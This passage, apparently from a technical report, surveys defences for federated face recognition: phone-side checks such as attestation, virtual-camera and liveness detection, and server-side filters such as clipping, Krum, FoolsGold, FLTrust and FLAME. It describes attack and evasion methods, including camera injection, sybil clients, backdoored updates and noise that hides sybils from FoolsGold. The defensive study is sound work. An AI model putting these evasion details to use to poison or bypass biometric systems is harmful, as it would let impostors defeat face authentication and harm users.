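The server in a federated system never receives the enrolment images, so only software on the phone can inspect them before they affect the shared recogniser. An app can run six kinds of check, roughly in this order.

| Check | What it can detect | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | A modified app or operating system | A protected key in the phone's hardware |
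| Injection attack detection | Pictures that did not come from the phone's camera | Camera settings, motion sensors or both |
| Presentation attack detection | A photo, screen or mask in front of the camera | An ordinary camera, ideally with a depth or infrared sensor |
| Picture quality | Blur, poor light, a small or covered face | An ordinary camera |
| Morph and generated-face detection | Traces of blending or synthesis | Computing power for another network |
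| Comparison with other pictures | A change of person, or several people in one enrolment | A template, an identity document or the other enrolment pictures |

Most of these checks produce a score, and the developer sets a threshold. The miss rate is the share of attacks that the check accepts, and the false alarm rate is the share of honest enrolments that it rejects. Researchers often report only the average of the two, called the average error below.

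### Proof that the app and phone are genuine

A check on the phone can stop an outsider, such as a colleague who holds up a photo of the owner. But someone who controls the phone can remove the check, report a pass that never happened, or replace the model update after training. To rule this out, the server needs evidence from hardware that the attacker cannot alter.

Apple and Google both offer such evidence, called attestation. In Apple's version, described in *Validating apps that connect to your server*, the app creates a cryptographic key on the device and obtains proof that the key is valid, and the developer's server verifies that proof. The app then signs important messages with the key, and the server checks each signature. A federated app could sign every update this way, together with the results of its enrolment checks.

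Attestation may also help against sybils. Apple's *Secure your apps with App Attest* (2026) describes a fraud metric, an approximate count of the keys attested on one device over 30 days. An attacker who ran many fake clients through one compromised iPhone would raise this count.

Google's equivalent, Play Integrity, returns verdicts of different strengths. According to Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices*, they have had these meanings since May 2025:

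| Verdict | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| Basic integrity | The check ran on a physical Android device, whose operating system may be modified |
| Device integrity | The phone runs a manufacturer's certified Android system, with its bootloader locked |
| Strong integrity | The phone has also had security updates within the past year |

The basic verdict is weak protection here because rooted phones, whose users fully control the operating system, can still receive it. The German interior ministry's guidelines for digital identity wallets require the strong verdict on Android 13 and later. That excludes some honest people, since Google estimated that the update requirement would reduce strong verdicts by about 14.5%. A federated app could let phones without a strong verdict use the shared recogniser but not train it. The recogniser would then learn less from people with older phones.

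Developers can also request attestation directly from Android's hardware. GrapheneOS's *Attestation compatibility guide* recommends this because the hardware signs details such as the system's patch level, which an attacker who takes over the system after start-up can't easily fake. GrapheneOS, which makes an alternative version of Android, has an interest in checks that accept more than manufacturers' own systems. Few apps use the direct route. *KeyDroid* (2025) found that the Android apps it studied requested attestation for only 0.98% of their keys, though this count probably leaves out apps that rely on Play Integrity.

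Joia Neto, Chinea Perez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Extending Layered Attestation into ARM Application Run-Times* that both companies' services verify the app and the system at or near launch, but not what the app does afterwards. An attacker who exploits a bug in the running app could swap the picture, or change a failed check to a pass, before the app signs the result, and the signature would still be valid.

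Joia Neto and colleagues built a prototype that uses a recent feature of ARM processors to protect part of an app's memory from the rest of the app. Its overhead was roughly a tenth to a fiftieth of that of running the protected code as a separate process. They tested it on video decryption and on monitoring the app's own execution. A face app might run its liveness check and sign the result in the protected memory, though this is an inference. The design still depends on an uncompromised operating system.

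Android protects camera frames only during built-in enrolment, so verifying that the app is genuine doesn't prove that its pictures came from the camera. A camera that signed each frame in hardware would solve much of this problem, but it would also sign a picture of a photo held in front of it.

### Pictures that never passed through the lens

In an injection attack, software or hardware feeds the app a picture or video in place of the camera's output. Chris Allgrove of Ingenium Biometric Laboratories, a testing company, says the methods include virtual cameras, video capture cards, phone emulators and exploits of the app or operating system. In Biometric Update's *Fraud, evolved*, he says injection is somewhat harder to start than holding up a photo but much easier to repeat on a large scale. One online community that shares methods has 45,000 users. Injection would also let an attacker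 give each sybil its own face without printing or wearing anything.

Most of these attacks target Android, according to Allgrove, but iPhones are no longer a rare target. iProov, which sells face verification, reports that injection attacks rose by 741% overall in a year. Biometric Update's *Biometric injection attack surge spreads to iOS* reports that attacks on iOS rose by 1,151% in the second half of 2025 compared with a year earlier. These vendor figures don't show how common the attacks are because they have no stated base. A rise from 2 attacks to 25 is also an increase of 1,150%. The figures are still a reason not to treat an enrolment as safe just because it came from an iPhone.

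One way to detect injection is to test how the camera responds to changes in settings. Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual camera detection*, had a web page request different picture heights and frame rates, then recorded what the camera delivered and how quickly. A real camera has to reconfigure its hardware, while a virtual one only changes settings in software. In one pair of sessions, the real camera took about 60 times as long as the virtual one to switch to a height of 240 pixels. When the page requested 640 pixels, the real camera switched to that height and the virtual one stayed at 360.

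Across 30,000 honest sessions and 2,812 attacks, the differences were much less clear:

| Attacks missed | Honest sessions rejected |
|---|---|
| 10% | 14.6% |
| 1% | 68.3% |
| 0.1% | 91.7% |

This check is too inaccurate to block enrolments by itself. Kurmankhojayev and colleagues say training on more data improved the results noticeably, and recommend using it with other checks. About three quarters of the sessions came from Android devices, but all ran in web browsers, so results might differ in a phone app. The check also can't detect an attacker who lets the real camera answer the requests and then overwrites its pictures.

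The phone's movement provides separate evidence. People tilt a phone upright to take a selfie, hold it fairly still and then lower it, whereas a phone on a stand barely moves. In *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks*, Rantahalvari, Silvén and colleagues (2026) recorded 375 selfie captures from 30 seated people, all on the same phone model, and tested several detectors on 35 recordings that imitated attacks.

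The detector with the lowest overall miss rate missed 32% of the imitation attacks and rejected 2.4% of honest captures. It caught all six recordings of a phone lying on a table or mount, but six are far too few to show that it always catches a stationary phone. It missed 2 of the 11 recordings (18%) in which someone held the phone in front of another screen, and 14 of the 18 (78%) in which the movement was genuine but the capture time was off by 1.5 to 3 seconds. The 32% is the average of the miss rates for these three groups, weighted equally. The calculation took under half a millisecond on a desktop computer, so speed is unlikely to be a problem on a phone.

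Rantahalvari and colleagues say their check cannot detect someone who replaces the video on a rooted phone while holding the phone normally, because the movement is genuine. The movement data is also sensitive, since another method could tell participants apart by it with an error rate of about 1% within the same session. An app should therefore analyse the data on the phone and then discard it.

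### Live faces, photos and masks

Presentation attack detectors are now small enough for ordinary phones. In *Flow Augmentation and Knowledge Distillation for Lightweight Face Presentation Attack Detection*, Jabbar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) trained a large network on pictures together with maps of how each pixel moved between two video frames. They then trained a 13.4-megabyte network to reproduce the large network's scores from a single picture, without the motion maps, which take a lot of computation. Khan (2026), in *Face Presentation Attack Detection via Content-Adaptive Spatial Operators*, reached a similar size by adding filters that adapt to each part of the picture.

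| Measure | Jabbar and colleagues | Khan |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 3.5 million | 3.6 million |
| Average error on ROSE-Youtu: photos, replays and paper masks | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Average error on SiW-Mv2: 14 attack types, including makeup and partial coverings | 5.8% | 3.1% |

Jabbar and colleagues' network processed 52 pictures a second (about 19 milliseconds each) on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for edge devices. Khan measured 19 to 49 milliseconds for four other small networks on the same board. Times on a phone will differ, but enrolment can easily tolerate a delay of about this length.

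These error rates come from networks trained and tested on different parts of the same dataset, and accuracy usually falls on a new one. In *Principles of Designing Robust Remote Face Anti-Spoofing Systems*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) compiled results from many earlier methods. One of these, PatchNet, had average errors of 0% to 2.9% on the OULU-NPU dataset when trained on that dataset, and 11.8% when trained on three others. Across 20 methods tested on datasets they had not been trained on, the average error ranged from 3.0% to 15.6%.

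Even those tests used only familiar attacks (printed photos and replayed videos), though with new people, cameras and lighting. A new type of attack can be much harder to detect, as the mask test below shows. *Exploring the Security of Mobile Face Recognition* (2025), a survey of attacks and defences on smartphones, still lists unseen and AI-generated attacks as open problems.

Depth and infrared sensors give the phone evidence that an ordinary picture lacks. Depth sensors can detect that a printed photo or a screen is flat, and infrared light can reveal differences between skin and other materials. Khan finds such systems more robust, but they need special hardware. Xu and colleagues recommend sensors that actively probe the scene, and consider single-picture checks suitable only for low-value transactions on a trusted device. The published error rates don't allow a fair comparison between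 the two kinds of hardware, which would require testing both on the same people and attacks. Android's limit of 7% for its strongest class of sensor is a minimum standard, and doesn't show how well any particular depth camera performs.

A live person wearing a manipulated pattern can pass even a very good liveness check, because the face is live. The access devices that accepted the FIBA pattern had liveness checks, and the sticky-note backdoor often passed one too. Chen and colleagues advise having people take off masks, and the same advice could extend to sunglasses and stickers. Removing these items would make such attacks harder when enrolment is supervised or well checked, though a subtle makeup pattern might still go unnoticed.

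### Training the liveness check federally

The liveness check needs varied training data, but the organisations that collect pictures of attacks often can't share them. In *Federated Face Presentation Attack Detection*, Shao, Perera and colleagues (2020) proposed FedPAD, in which several data centres train a shared liveness network on their own pictures. Phones download the finished network but don't train it, because they hold only pictures of genuine faces, not attacks.

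In each of four tests, three datasets stood in for data centres and a fourth for the users. FedPAD's average error was 32.2%, compared with 27.3% when one network trained on all the data together. Networks trained at a single centre had errors between 27% and 49%, depending on the datasets. Federated training therefore helped overall, but FedPAD was far too inaccurate to protect a real system. The newer methods that Xu and colleagues compiled do much better on the same four datasets.

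Shao and colleagues also trained FedPAD only on photo and video attacks and tested it on 3D masks. The average error was 47.0%, close to guessing. Adding a centre with a different set of mask pictures reduced it to 34.7%. Much of the initial error came from the threshold, which the team had set using the data centres' pictures. With a threshold chosen on the mask data itself, the error would have been 18.3%. A developer who adopts a liveness network should therefore test both the network and its threshold on the intended phones.

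Federated training gives an attacker another model to poison. FedPAD weights every centre equally, so each of the three centres in the main tests had a third of the influence. A dishonest centre could label images of one kind of mask as live faces, and every phone would download the weakened check. Shao and colleagues did not test such an attack. But a server's operator can vet three organisations far more easily than thousands of anonymous phones, and false enrolments on users' phones never enter FedPAD's training.

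That second advantage would disappear if phones also trained the liveness network. Developers may be tempted to do this because *A Survey on Federated Learning in Human Sensing* includes other work on federated liveness checks. A phone has no independent way to label its pictures. If it treats every accepted enrolment as live, a photo that fools the check becomes a training example of a live face, and the network gets worse at rejecting similar photos. The attacker could also plant a backdoor in the check, like the one described in the previous section. It would be safer for vetted organisations to train the liveness network separately and for phones to train only the recogniser.

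### Picture quality

A quality check detects blur, bad lighting, extreme head angles and faces that are too small. It needs no special hardware, and when it rejects an honest user, the app can ask for another picture.

Checking image resolution may improve security mainly by keeping the other checks reliable. In Khan's tests on the ROSE-Youtu dataset, the liveness network's average error was 0.8% with images of 256 by 256 pixels and 7.7% with images of 64 by 64. Using 512 by 512 pixels lowered the error only to 0.6% and took about four times as much computation as 256 by 256. An app should therefore enforce a minimum resolution before it relies on a liveness result.

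High image quality is weak evidence that an enrolment is genuine, because an attacker can easily inject a sharp, well-lit photo of the wrong person. In Le Roux and colleagues' tests, a quality check brought no reliable benefit. A strict check may also exclude people with old cameras from training, and a badly tuned one could treat darker skin as poor lighting. Developers should measure the check's rejection rate separately for different groups of users and phone models.

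### Morphed and generated faces

Detectors for generated faces look for traces left by the generating software, such as odd textures or inconsistent blending. They work well on fakes from familiar software but less well on unfamiliar ones. Xu and colleagues compiled results in which six detectors had at least a 98% chance of scoring a fake face as more suspicious than a real one on FaceForensics++, a well-known test collection. On Celeb-DF, an unfamiliar collection with better fakes, the chance fell to between 67% and 84%, compared with 50% for guessing.

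Generated-face detectors cannot catch an attacker who injects an unedited recording of a real person. They could also raise false alarms on genuine images, because phone cameras automatically smooth skin and sharpen details. Their results therefore seem more useful as one source of suspicion than as a reason to reject an enrolment outright. The detectors also need regular retraining as image generators improve.

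Comparing a submitted picture with a live one may not expose a morph either. A new picture of the owner can match a template that also matches an accomplice, as the earlier midpoint example showed, so a match doesn't prove that the submitted picture is genuine. If the app accepts only live captures, the attacker has to inject the morph, and the earlier checks have some chance of detecting the injection.

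### Comparison with other pictures

Comparing the pictures within one enrolment with each other is the simplest check, and may be the most useful for protecting the shared recogniser. Strangers' embeddings are close to 90 degrees apart, so a limit of about 70 degrees would usually reveal two unrelated people enrolled under one name while allowing for normal changes in the owner's appearance. This would catch the family tablet with several users' faces, and should also catch the most effective poisoning method in Le Roux and colleagues' tests, which put pictures of many different people under one identity.

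The phone should make this comparison with a fixed extractor from a trusted source. If an attacker had planted a backdoor in the current shared extractor and the phone used it, the trigger could make different people's pictures look alike. Even with a trusted extractor, the comparison would miss close lookalikes and triggers that appear only on one person's own pictures. These expectations follow from the geometry of embeddings, and a developer would need to test them on real enrolments.

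A phone can also compare a new enrolment with the owner's earlier template. This detects an attacker who knows the PIN and tries to replace the owner's face with their own. It can't detect a disguise that moves the new template only halfway towards an accomplice, because the new template still matches the old one. If the earlier template was false, the comparison would keep the impostor enrolled and reject the rightful owner. The app therefore needs another way for owners to prove who they are, such as a visit to a bank branch.

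At the first enrolment, the phone has no earlier template to compare with the new image, but the user may have an identity document. Rantahalvari and colleagues describe commercial systems that read the portrait from a document's chip, verify the issuer's digital signature and compare the portrait with a selfie. This check requires a phone that can read contactless chips. It would prevent most enrolments of invented people, who have no signed document, but would not stop a colluding owner or someone whose official portrait is a morph.

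An app could also require the user to pass the phone's built-in face unlock immediately before it takes its own enrolment pictures. The app would learn only that the unlock succeeded, so this would not prove that the same person unlocked the phone and appeared in the pictures. However, an outsider would have to defeat two separate systems within a few seconds.

### How many honest people a check flags

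Bad enrolments are probably rare, so most of the people that even an accurate check flags will be honest. If 100 of 100,000 enrolments are bad, a check with a 5% miss rate and a 2% false alarm rate would flag, on average, 95 bad enrolments and 1,998 honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad enrolments | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Honest enrolments | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
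| Total | 2,093 | 97,907 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 2,093 flagged enrolments are bad, so if the app blocked everyone it flagged, it would turn away about 21 honest people for each attacker. With the virtual camera check set to miss 10% of attacks, the app would catch 90 bad enrolments and flag about 14,600 honest ones.

Running more checks can improve or worsen the results, depending on how the app combines them. This example assumes a second check with the same error rates as the first and independent errors.

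| Rule for flagging an enrolment | Bad enrolments caught | Honest enrolments flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One check fails it, and there is no other | 95 | 1,998 |
| Either of two checks fails it | 99.75 | 3,956 |
| Both checks fail it | 90.25 | 40 |

Five checks that each wrongly flag 2% of honest users would together flag about 10% of them if the errors were independent and failing any one check were enough. In practice, the errors will often be related. Dim light can confuse both a liveness check and a generated-face detector, and an attacker who controls the phone can defeat every check at once.

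The check in the first table would still help the shared recogniser considerably, by cutting the bad share of the training enrolments from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 20,000. In Le Roux and colleagues' central training tests, a backdoor worked almost every time at 1 in 1,000 and rarely at 1 in 10,000. This comparison is rough because federated training behaves differently and the 5% miss rate is an average over many kinds of attack. An attacker who finds one method that passes the check can use it for all 100 enrolments.

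### Using a flagged enrolment without training on it

When an enrolment is flagged, the app can still let the new template unlock the phone, or the app itself, but keep the pictures out of federated training. An honest owner then notices no difference, and a bad enrolment affects one account instead of everyone's recogniser. Leaving 2% of honest enrolments out of training would probably reduce the shared recogniser's accuracy only slightly.

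This compromise suits uses where the owner could get in with a PIN anyway. A bank that treats the face as proof of identity should limit a flagged template to low-risk actions until the owner passes another check, such as the document comparison. An attestation failure should trigger a stricter response than a blurry picture, because it makes every other result from that phone less trustworthy.

The server has to enforce the exclusion of failed enrolments, since a modified app could send an update anyway. It can accept updates only from phones with a recent attestation and a signed statement that the enrolment passed. The statement can be a pass or fail, so the server doesn't need the pictures or the individual scores. A phone that an attacker compromises after launch can still sign a false statement.

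If the checks flag people with uncommon faces or cheap cameras more often, and the app permanently excludes flagged enrolments from training, the shared recogniser will learn less about these people and may reject them more often in future. The app should therefore offer a second capture in better conditions and let the enrolment join training if it passes. It should also limit the number of attempts, because each one gives an attacker another chance. If the checks miss 5% of bad enrolments, a bad enrolment has about a 14% chance of passing at least once in three independent attempts.

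## Filtering updates at the server

Some bad enrolments will pass every check on the phone, and an attacker who controls a phone can skip the checks. The server is the last place to stop the resulting update before it reaches other users. It can't inspect the pictures, because each phone sends only a list of millions of numbers. It can treat each list as a vector, compare its length and direction with those of the others, and shrink it, give it less weight or discard it. Researchers call such methods robust aggregation.

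The server can filter updates only if it sees each phone's update separately, which secure aggregation prevents. In FedFace, robust averaging also doesn't protect against a phone that submits a class embedding close to another person's, because the server doesn't average class embeddings.

Researchers have tested most of these methods on classifiers with a fixed set of classes, such as the ten digits. The results may not carry over to open-set recognition, in which a phone must match people who were not in the training data.

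### Clipping, trimming and picking the middle

Norm clipping shortens any update $\Delta$ that is longer than a limit $S$ and leaves its direction unchanged:

$$\Delta' = \Delta \cdot \min\left(1,\; \frac{S}{\|\Delta\|}\right)$$

Clipping shortens any update longer than a limit $S$ to length $S$. It assumes that honest updates rarely need to be longer than that, and it doesn't try to identify attackers. With 100 equally weighted phones, one phone can move the shared model by at most $S/100$ per round, so clipping prevents an attacker from enlarging its update a hundredfold, as model replacement requires. Ten fake phones can still move the model by $S/10$ per round, and small changes can add up over many rounds.

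Three older rules treat unusual values as suspicious. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, describe them as follows:

- **Coordinate-wise median.** For each number in the model, the server sorts the phones' values and uses the middle one.
- **Trimmed mean.** For each number, the server drops the $k$ highest and $k$ lowest values and averages the rest. To be safe, $k$ must be at least the number of malicious phones, so they have to make up less than half of the total.
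- **Krum.** The server compares whole updates. With $n$ updates and at most $f$ attackers, it adds up the squared distances from each update to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours, then uses the update with the smallest total as the new shared update.

A variant called Multi-Krum removes the $f$ updates with the largest totals and averages the others. All these rules assume that most phones are honest and that the honest ones send broadly similar updates.

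Suppose five phones propose changing one number in the model by 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 10.

| Rule | Result | Treatment of the 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.84 | Counts in full |
| Clipping at the median size, 1.1 | 1.04 | Counts as 1.1 |
| Median | 1.1 | Counts only as a value above the middle |
| Trimmed mean, one value from each end | 1.1 | Dropped |
| Multi-Krum, allowing for one attacker | 1.05 | Dropped |

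If the 10 comes from an attacker, every rule except the mean works well.

### When the outlier is an honest person

The 10 could also come from an honest phone whose owner looks unlike the other four. The median and the trimmed mean would still be 1.1, the change that suits the other four owners, and the extractor would learn almost nothing from the fifth phone.

FedFace's training rule makes this situation likely because pictures that fit badly produce larger updates to the extractor. If most owners' pictures fall short of the target similarity by 0.05 and an unusual owner's fall short by 0.3, the unusual owner's phone sends an update about six times as large. If the server discards that update, the pictures fit just as badly in the next round and the phone's update stands out again.

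The problem is worse when each phone holds only one identity, because each phone may need a change that no other phone needs. In an extreme case, five phones each send an update that adds 1 to a different number and leaves the other four unchanged. For every number, the server receives one 1 and four 0s. The mean is 0.2, so the extractor still learns a little from every phone, whereas taking the median gives 0 and discards all five changes.

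Krum can select an attacker's update over an honest one. Suppose ten honest phones and three sybils all send updates of length 1. The honest updates are perpendicular to one another, and the sybils' updates are identical and perpendicular to the honest ones. Any two perpendicular updates have a squared distance of 2. With $n = 13$ and $f = 3$, Krum scores each update by summing its squared distances to its eight nearest neighbours. An honest update scores 8 × 2 = 16, while a sybil's update has two neighbours at distance 0 and scores 6 × 2 = 12. Krum therefore selects a sybil's update, and Multi-Krum removes three honest ones.

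In *The Limitations of Federated Learning in Sybil Settings*, Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh observed this effect on handwritten digits. When each of ten honest clients held images of a different digit, Multi-Krum removed honest clients and kept the sybils, whose updates varied less.

*FUSE* (2026) measured how often filters reject the clients that the model serves worst. It tested classifiers in a form of federated learning that deliberately gives more weight to clients with a high loss. A filter based on update length rejected 22% to 36% of the honest submissions with the highest losses, and up to 92% under one attack. It caught only 61% to 69% of malicious submissions. *FUSE*'s own filter rejected at most 10% of the high-loss honest submissions and at least 86% of the malicious ones, so the conflict is less severe for some filters than for others.

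*A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) cites a finding by Touat and colleagues that standard robust methods can exclude honest clients with rare data, particularly members of minority groups. None of the studies discussed here breaks down the resulting face recognition errors by age, sex or skin colour. The people most at risk are probably those who are rare among an app's users or whom the starting extractor already recognises poorly. They would differ between apps. For example, older people might be rare among users of a university's door system but not among users of a pension provider's app.

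An attacker can also harm one group without sending an outlier. *Fairis* (2026) describes attacks that make the model less fair while keeping overall accuracy and the size of the update normal. A distance-based rule can't detect these attacks, so *Fairis* weights updates by a fairness score instead. To do this for face recognition, a server would probably need test pictures labelled by group.

When honest phones differ this much, clipping updates is safer than discarding them. Clipping reduces an unusual owner's influence but still lets the extractor move in the direction that owner needs.

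### Clients that resemble each other too closely

FoolsGold, Fung and colleagues' defence, penalises clients whose updates are too similar to each other, whereas the usual test penalises updates that differ too much from the rest. It assumes that sybils with a common goal send more similar updates than honest clients do.

The server adds up each phone's updates over all rounds so far and calculates the cosine similarity between every pair of totals. Phone $i$'s weight starts at $1 - v_i$, where $v_i$ is its highest similarity to any other phone. An adjustment called pardoning reduces the penalty for an honest phone that happens to resemble a sybil. The server then rescales the weights and pushes them towards 0 or 1. With the default settings, a phone whose highest similarity is above about 0.62 gets no weight and one below about 0.38 gets full weight, provided that at least one phone does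 not resemble any other.

FoolsGold suits phones with one owner each much better than Krum does. In the example with 13 phones, the three sybils have a similarity of 1 to each other and lose all their weight, while the ten honest phones keep theirs. Fung and colleagues tested FoolsGold on faces as well as digits, using ten people from VGGFace2 and five sybils. The attack succeeded about 1% of the time or less, no matter how they divided the pictures among the clients.

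FoolsGold cannot detect an attacker with only one phone, because no other phone sends similar updates. Fung and colleagues therefore combined it with Multi-Krum on the digits, and the combination stopped an attack by five sybils and a separate model replacement attack. Sybils can also evade FoolsGold by adding opposite noise to their updates, which makes the updates look different but cancels out in the average. To counter this, Fung and colleagues compared only the most influential numbers in the classifier's final layer. Phones that share an extractor have no common final classifier layer, so the countermeasure would need a new design and new tests.

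The server would also ignore updates from some honest users, such as someone who enrols on both a work phone and a private one and sends similar updates from each. FoolsGold requires the server to track each phone from round to round, which weakens privacy, and the server has little history to compare if phones take part only occasionally.

### A federated test on ten faces

*SaFL* (Ghafourian, Fierrez and colleagues, 2023) compared several defences on a federated face recogniser. Ten honest clients each held one person's pictures from VGGFace2 and together trained a small network, SqueezeNet, for 300 rounds. The attacker used up to four fake clients (sybils), which trained on pictures labelled with the wrong person's name.

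Sybil-aware Federated Learning (SaFL) groups clients whose accumulated updates point in similar directions. It replaces each group with the group's coordinate-wise median, so several sybils should count as one client. An honest client in a group still has some influence, whereas FoolsGold might ignore it completely.

With three sybils that shared a target, the attack succeeded 90% of the time under Multi-Krum, about as often as with no defence. The 13-phone calculation above, which has the same numbers of honest clients and sybils, may explain this. SaFL's most protective setting kept the success rate to at most 30%, and FoolsGold reduced it to zero.

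The effect on accuracy is harder to judge because Ghafourian and colleagues report only training loss. Without any sybils or defence, the loss stayed around 1 for much of the training. With four sybils it reached about 3.8 under FoolsGold, and about 6 when each sybil had a different target. If this is cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, a network that gave all ten people equal probability would have a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3. The success rate of zero under FoolsGold may therefore be partly because the network recognised hardly anyone. Fung and colleagues started with a pre-trained network in their test on ten faces and found that accuracy stayed high, so the set-up seems to matter a great deal.

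SaFL has a similar trade-off. A threshold of 0.6 gave the best protection, but the network learned best at 0.8, where its loss was close to that of undefended training. Developers reusing SaFL should also check two details of the published algorithm. Its formula groups more clients at 0.8 than at 0.6, yet 0.8 is described as the more lenient setting in the discussion of the results. The algorithm also adds each group's median once for every member, which would restore the influence that grouping is supposed to remove.

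The test provides little evidence of how well SaFL would protect phone unlocking. The network only had to identify ten people it had trained on, and the study did not measure how often the network accepts strangers or test any backdoor triggers. SaFL also assumes that every person's class receives at least one honest update in every round. That is unrealistic when a server picks 100 of 1,000 phones and each owner has one phone.

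### Comparison with trusted pictures

FLTrust doesn't depend on a majority of honest clients. The server collects a small, clean reference set, trains on it and uses its own update $g_0$ as the standard. Each phone's update $g_i$ receives a trust score, which is its cosine similarity to $g_0$, or zero if the similarity is negative. The server then gives all updates the same length as its own and averages them by trust score:

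$$T_i = \max\left(0,\; \cos(g_i, g_0)\right), \qquad g = \frac{1}{\sum_i T_i}\sum_i T_i\,\frac{\|g_0\|}{\|g_i\|}\,g_i$$

If three phones have similarities of 0.6, 0.2 and −0.1, their shares of the average are 75%, 25% and 0%.

Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust with 100 reference examples on five image datasets and one dataset of phone sensor readings. On CIFAR-10, which contains images of ten kinds of object, 20 of the 100 clients sent enlarged backdoor updates.

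| Rule | Error rate without an attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 16% | 100% |
| Trimmed mean | 24% | 96% |
| Median | 25% | 96% |
| Krum | 54% | 7% |
| FLTrust | 18% | 2% |

Krum stopped most of the attack but made the network useless for most purposes. FLTrust worked even when 40% to 60% of clients, depending on the dataset, were malicious and used attacks designed to lower its accuracy.

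FLTrust's weakness is that it needs a representative reference set. When 40% of the reference pictures came from one of the ten classes, its error rate on CIFAR-10 was between 18% and 27%, depending on the attack. At 80%, the error rate rose to 90% even without an attack, which is no better than guessing. The developer of a face recognition app would therefore need reference pictures that represent the app's users, cameras and lighting. With a skewed set, whole groups of users could receive low trust scores.

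Even a representative reference set might not be enough for open-set matching. In Cao and colleagues' tests, the reference set and the clients had the same classes, whereas the public pictures on a face server show people who don't use the app. A phone that trains on one owner may send an update nearly perpendicular to the server's. The similarity between the two would then be close to zero and could easily be negative, in which case the server ignores an honest update. The reference pictures also need to be new to the extractor. If it already fits them well, the server's update will be short and mostly noise, but the server will still use its direction and length as the standard for every phone's update.

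FLTrust also lengthens short updates, which could amplify noise from phones whose pictures the model already fits well. Cao and colleagues tried a version that only shortens long updates. On digits, its error rate was 6% under every attack, compared with 5% to 6% for the standard version. The shortening-only version seems a better choice for faces.

A server could test each phone's extractor for strange results on generated faces instead of comparing update directions. For example, it could render several invented people with and without the same glasses and check whether the glasses make the extractor treat different people as similar. This would catch only triggers that the tester thinks of.

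### Clustering, clipping and noise

Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021), in *FLAME*, combine three defences because an attacker can evade each one separately. In every round, the server does the following:

1. **Clustering.** It measures the angles between the phones' models and looks for one dense cluster that contains more than half of them. It discards everything outside the cluster.
2. **Clipping.** It shortens the remaining updates to the median length of all the updates in the round, then averages them with equal weights.
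3. **Noise.** It adds random noise to every number in the shared model, in proportion to the clipping limit, to blur any backdoor that is left.

FLAME uses clustering to remove backdoored updates that point in an unusual direction, clipping to limit those that an attacker has enlarged, and noise to counter those that look almost normal. Nguyen and colleagues prove that enough noise removes a backdoor from a linear model, but for neural networks they rely on experiments. They also assume that fewer than half the clients are malicious.

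In later tests with 16 honest and 4 malicious clients, FLAME wrongly flagged 31% to 32% of the honest ones on all four datasets (Abacha, Teo and colleagues, 2026, *FedSurrogate*). The size of the cluster kept in the first step probably explains this figure. A majority of 20 clients is 11, so if the cluster holds exactly 11 clients, all honest, it leaves out 5 of the 16 honest clients, or 31%.

FLAME stopped the backdoors in these tests, but it reduced accuracy more on harder tasks. Compared with plain averaging, it lost 0.3 percentage points on digits, 3.3 on pictures of clothing, 6.8 on CIFAR-10 and 13 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Face recognition has to separate far more than 100 people, so the loss could be large there too. The noise FLAME adds would also shift embeddings slightly, and a phone with a very strict threshold can tolerate little shift. With one owner per phone, the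 updates may not form a natural majority cluster.

### Newer filters for backdoors

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection* (Xu, Zhang and Hu, 2025) examines direction in more detail with a method called AlignIns, which calculates two figures for each update. The first is the update's cosine similarity to the current shared model. The second is the share of its largest 30% of numbers, by absolute value, that have the same sign as in most other updates. The server discards any client's update if either figure is more than one standard deviation from the median, then clips the rest.

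That limit is strict. If honest clients' figures followed a normal distribution, each test would discard about 32% of these clients, and two independent tests would together discard about 53%. This matters little if clients hold similar data, because the model can learn much the same things from those that remain. On CIFAR-10, with the data spread evenly over 20 clients, AlignIns was 88.6% accurate without an attack, compared with 89.5% for plain averaging. With 20% of clients malicious, it reduced the average backdoor success rate from 62% to 2%. It also worked with 100 clients, 20 of which took part in each round.

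Abacha and colleagues got very different results with AlignIns. Their method, FedSurrogate, first finds the five layers of the network on which clients disagree most, and clusters the clients using only those layers. A second test uses evidence from several rounds to find attackers inside the main cluster and honest clients outside it. The server keeps clients that are still flagged as malicious, but replaces their five suspicious layers with those of a similar trusted client and reduces their weight to 0.3.

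The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, 4 of them malicious. The data differed between clients, and the ranges cover three kinds of backdoor attack.

| Defence | Honest clients flagged | Attack success rate | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46–100% | 90.1% |
| FoolsGold | 33–42% | 1–70% | 86.3% |
| FLAME | 32% | 1–2% | 83.3% |
| AlignIns | 40–42% | 1–93% | 87.6% |
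| FedSurrogate | 5–9% | 2% | 87.7% |

AlignIns failed against two of the three attacks here but stopped all three on CIFAR-100. The two teams used different networks and poisoned different shares of the attackers' data, and each was promoting its own method. A developer can't assume that a published success rate will hold even in another experiment on the same pictures.

FedSurrogate kept attack success below 2% until malicious clients exceeded 35% of the total. Attack success rose to 15% with 40% malicious clients and to 75% with 45%. An attack that poisoned only a few important layers failed, but it caused FedSurrogate to flag 16% of honest clients on CIFAR-10.

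Anyone implementing the method will need to resolve a contradiction in the published description. The text says that honest clients score high in the second test, but the algorithm treats clients with low scores as honest. Abacha and colleagues have released their code, which should show which version is correct.

AlignIns and FedSurrogate could both work on an extractor, since neither needs a list of answers to compare updates. But the clients in their tests usually shared classes, which gave honest updates something in common. If each phone has only one owner, honest updates might differ most in the layers that tell people apart. FedSurrogate could then replace those layers in an unusual owner's update with layers from a more typical owner's. The phone would still count in the average, but the extractor would lose much of what it could have learned from that owner.

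### Voting between several recognisers

A server can also limit the damage by training several separate models. *CARVY-FL* (Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues, 2026) divides the clients into groups and trains one model per group, so a malicious client can corrupt only its own group's model. The models then vote on each picture.

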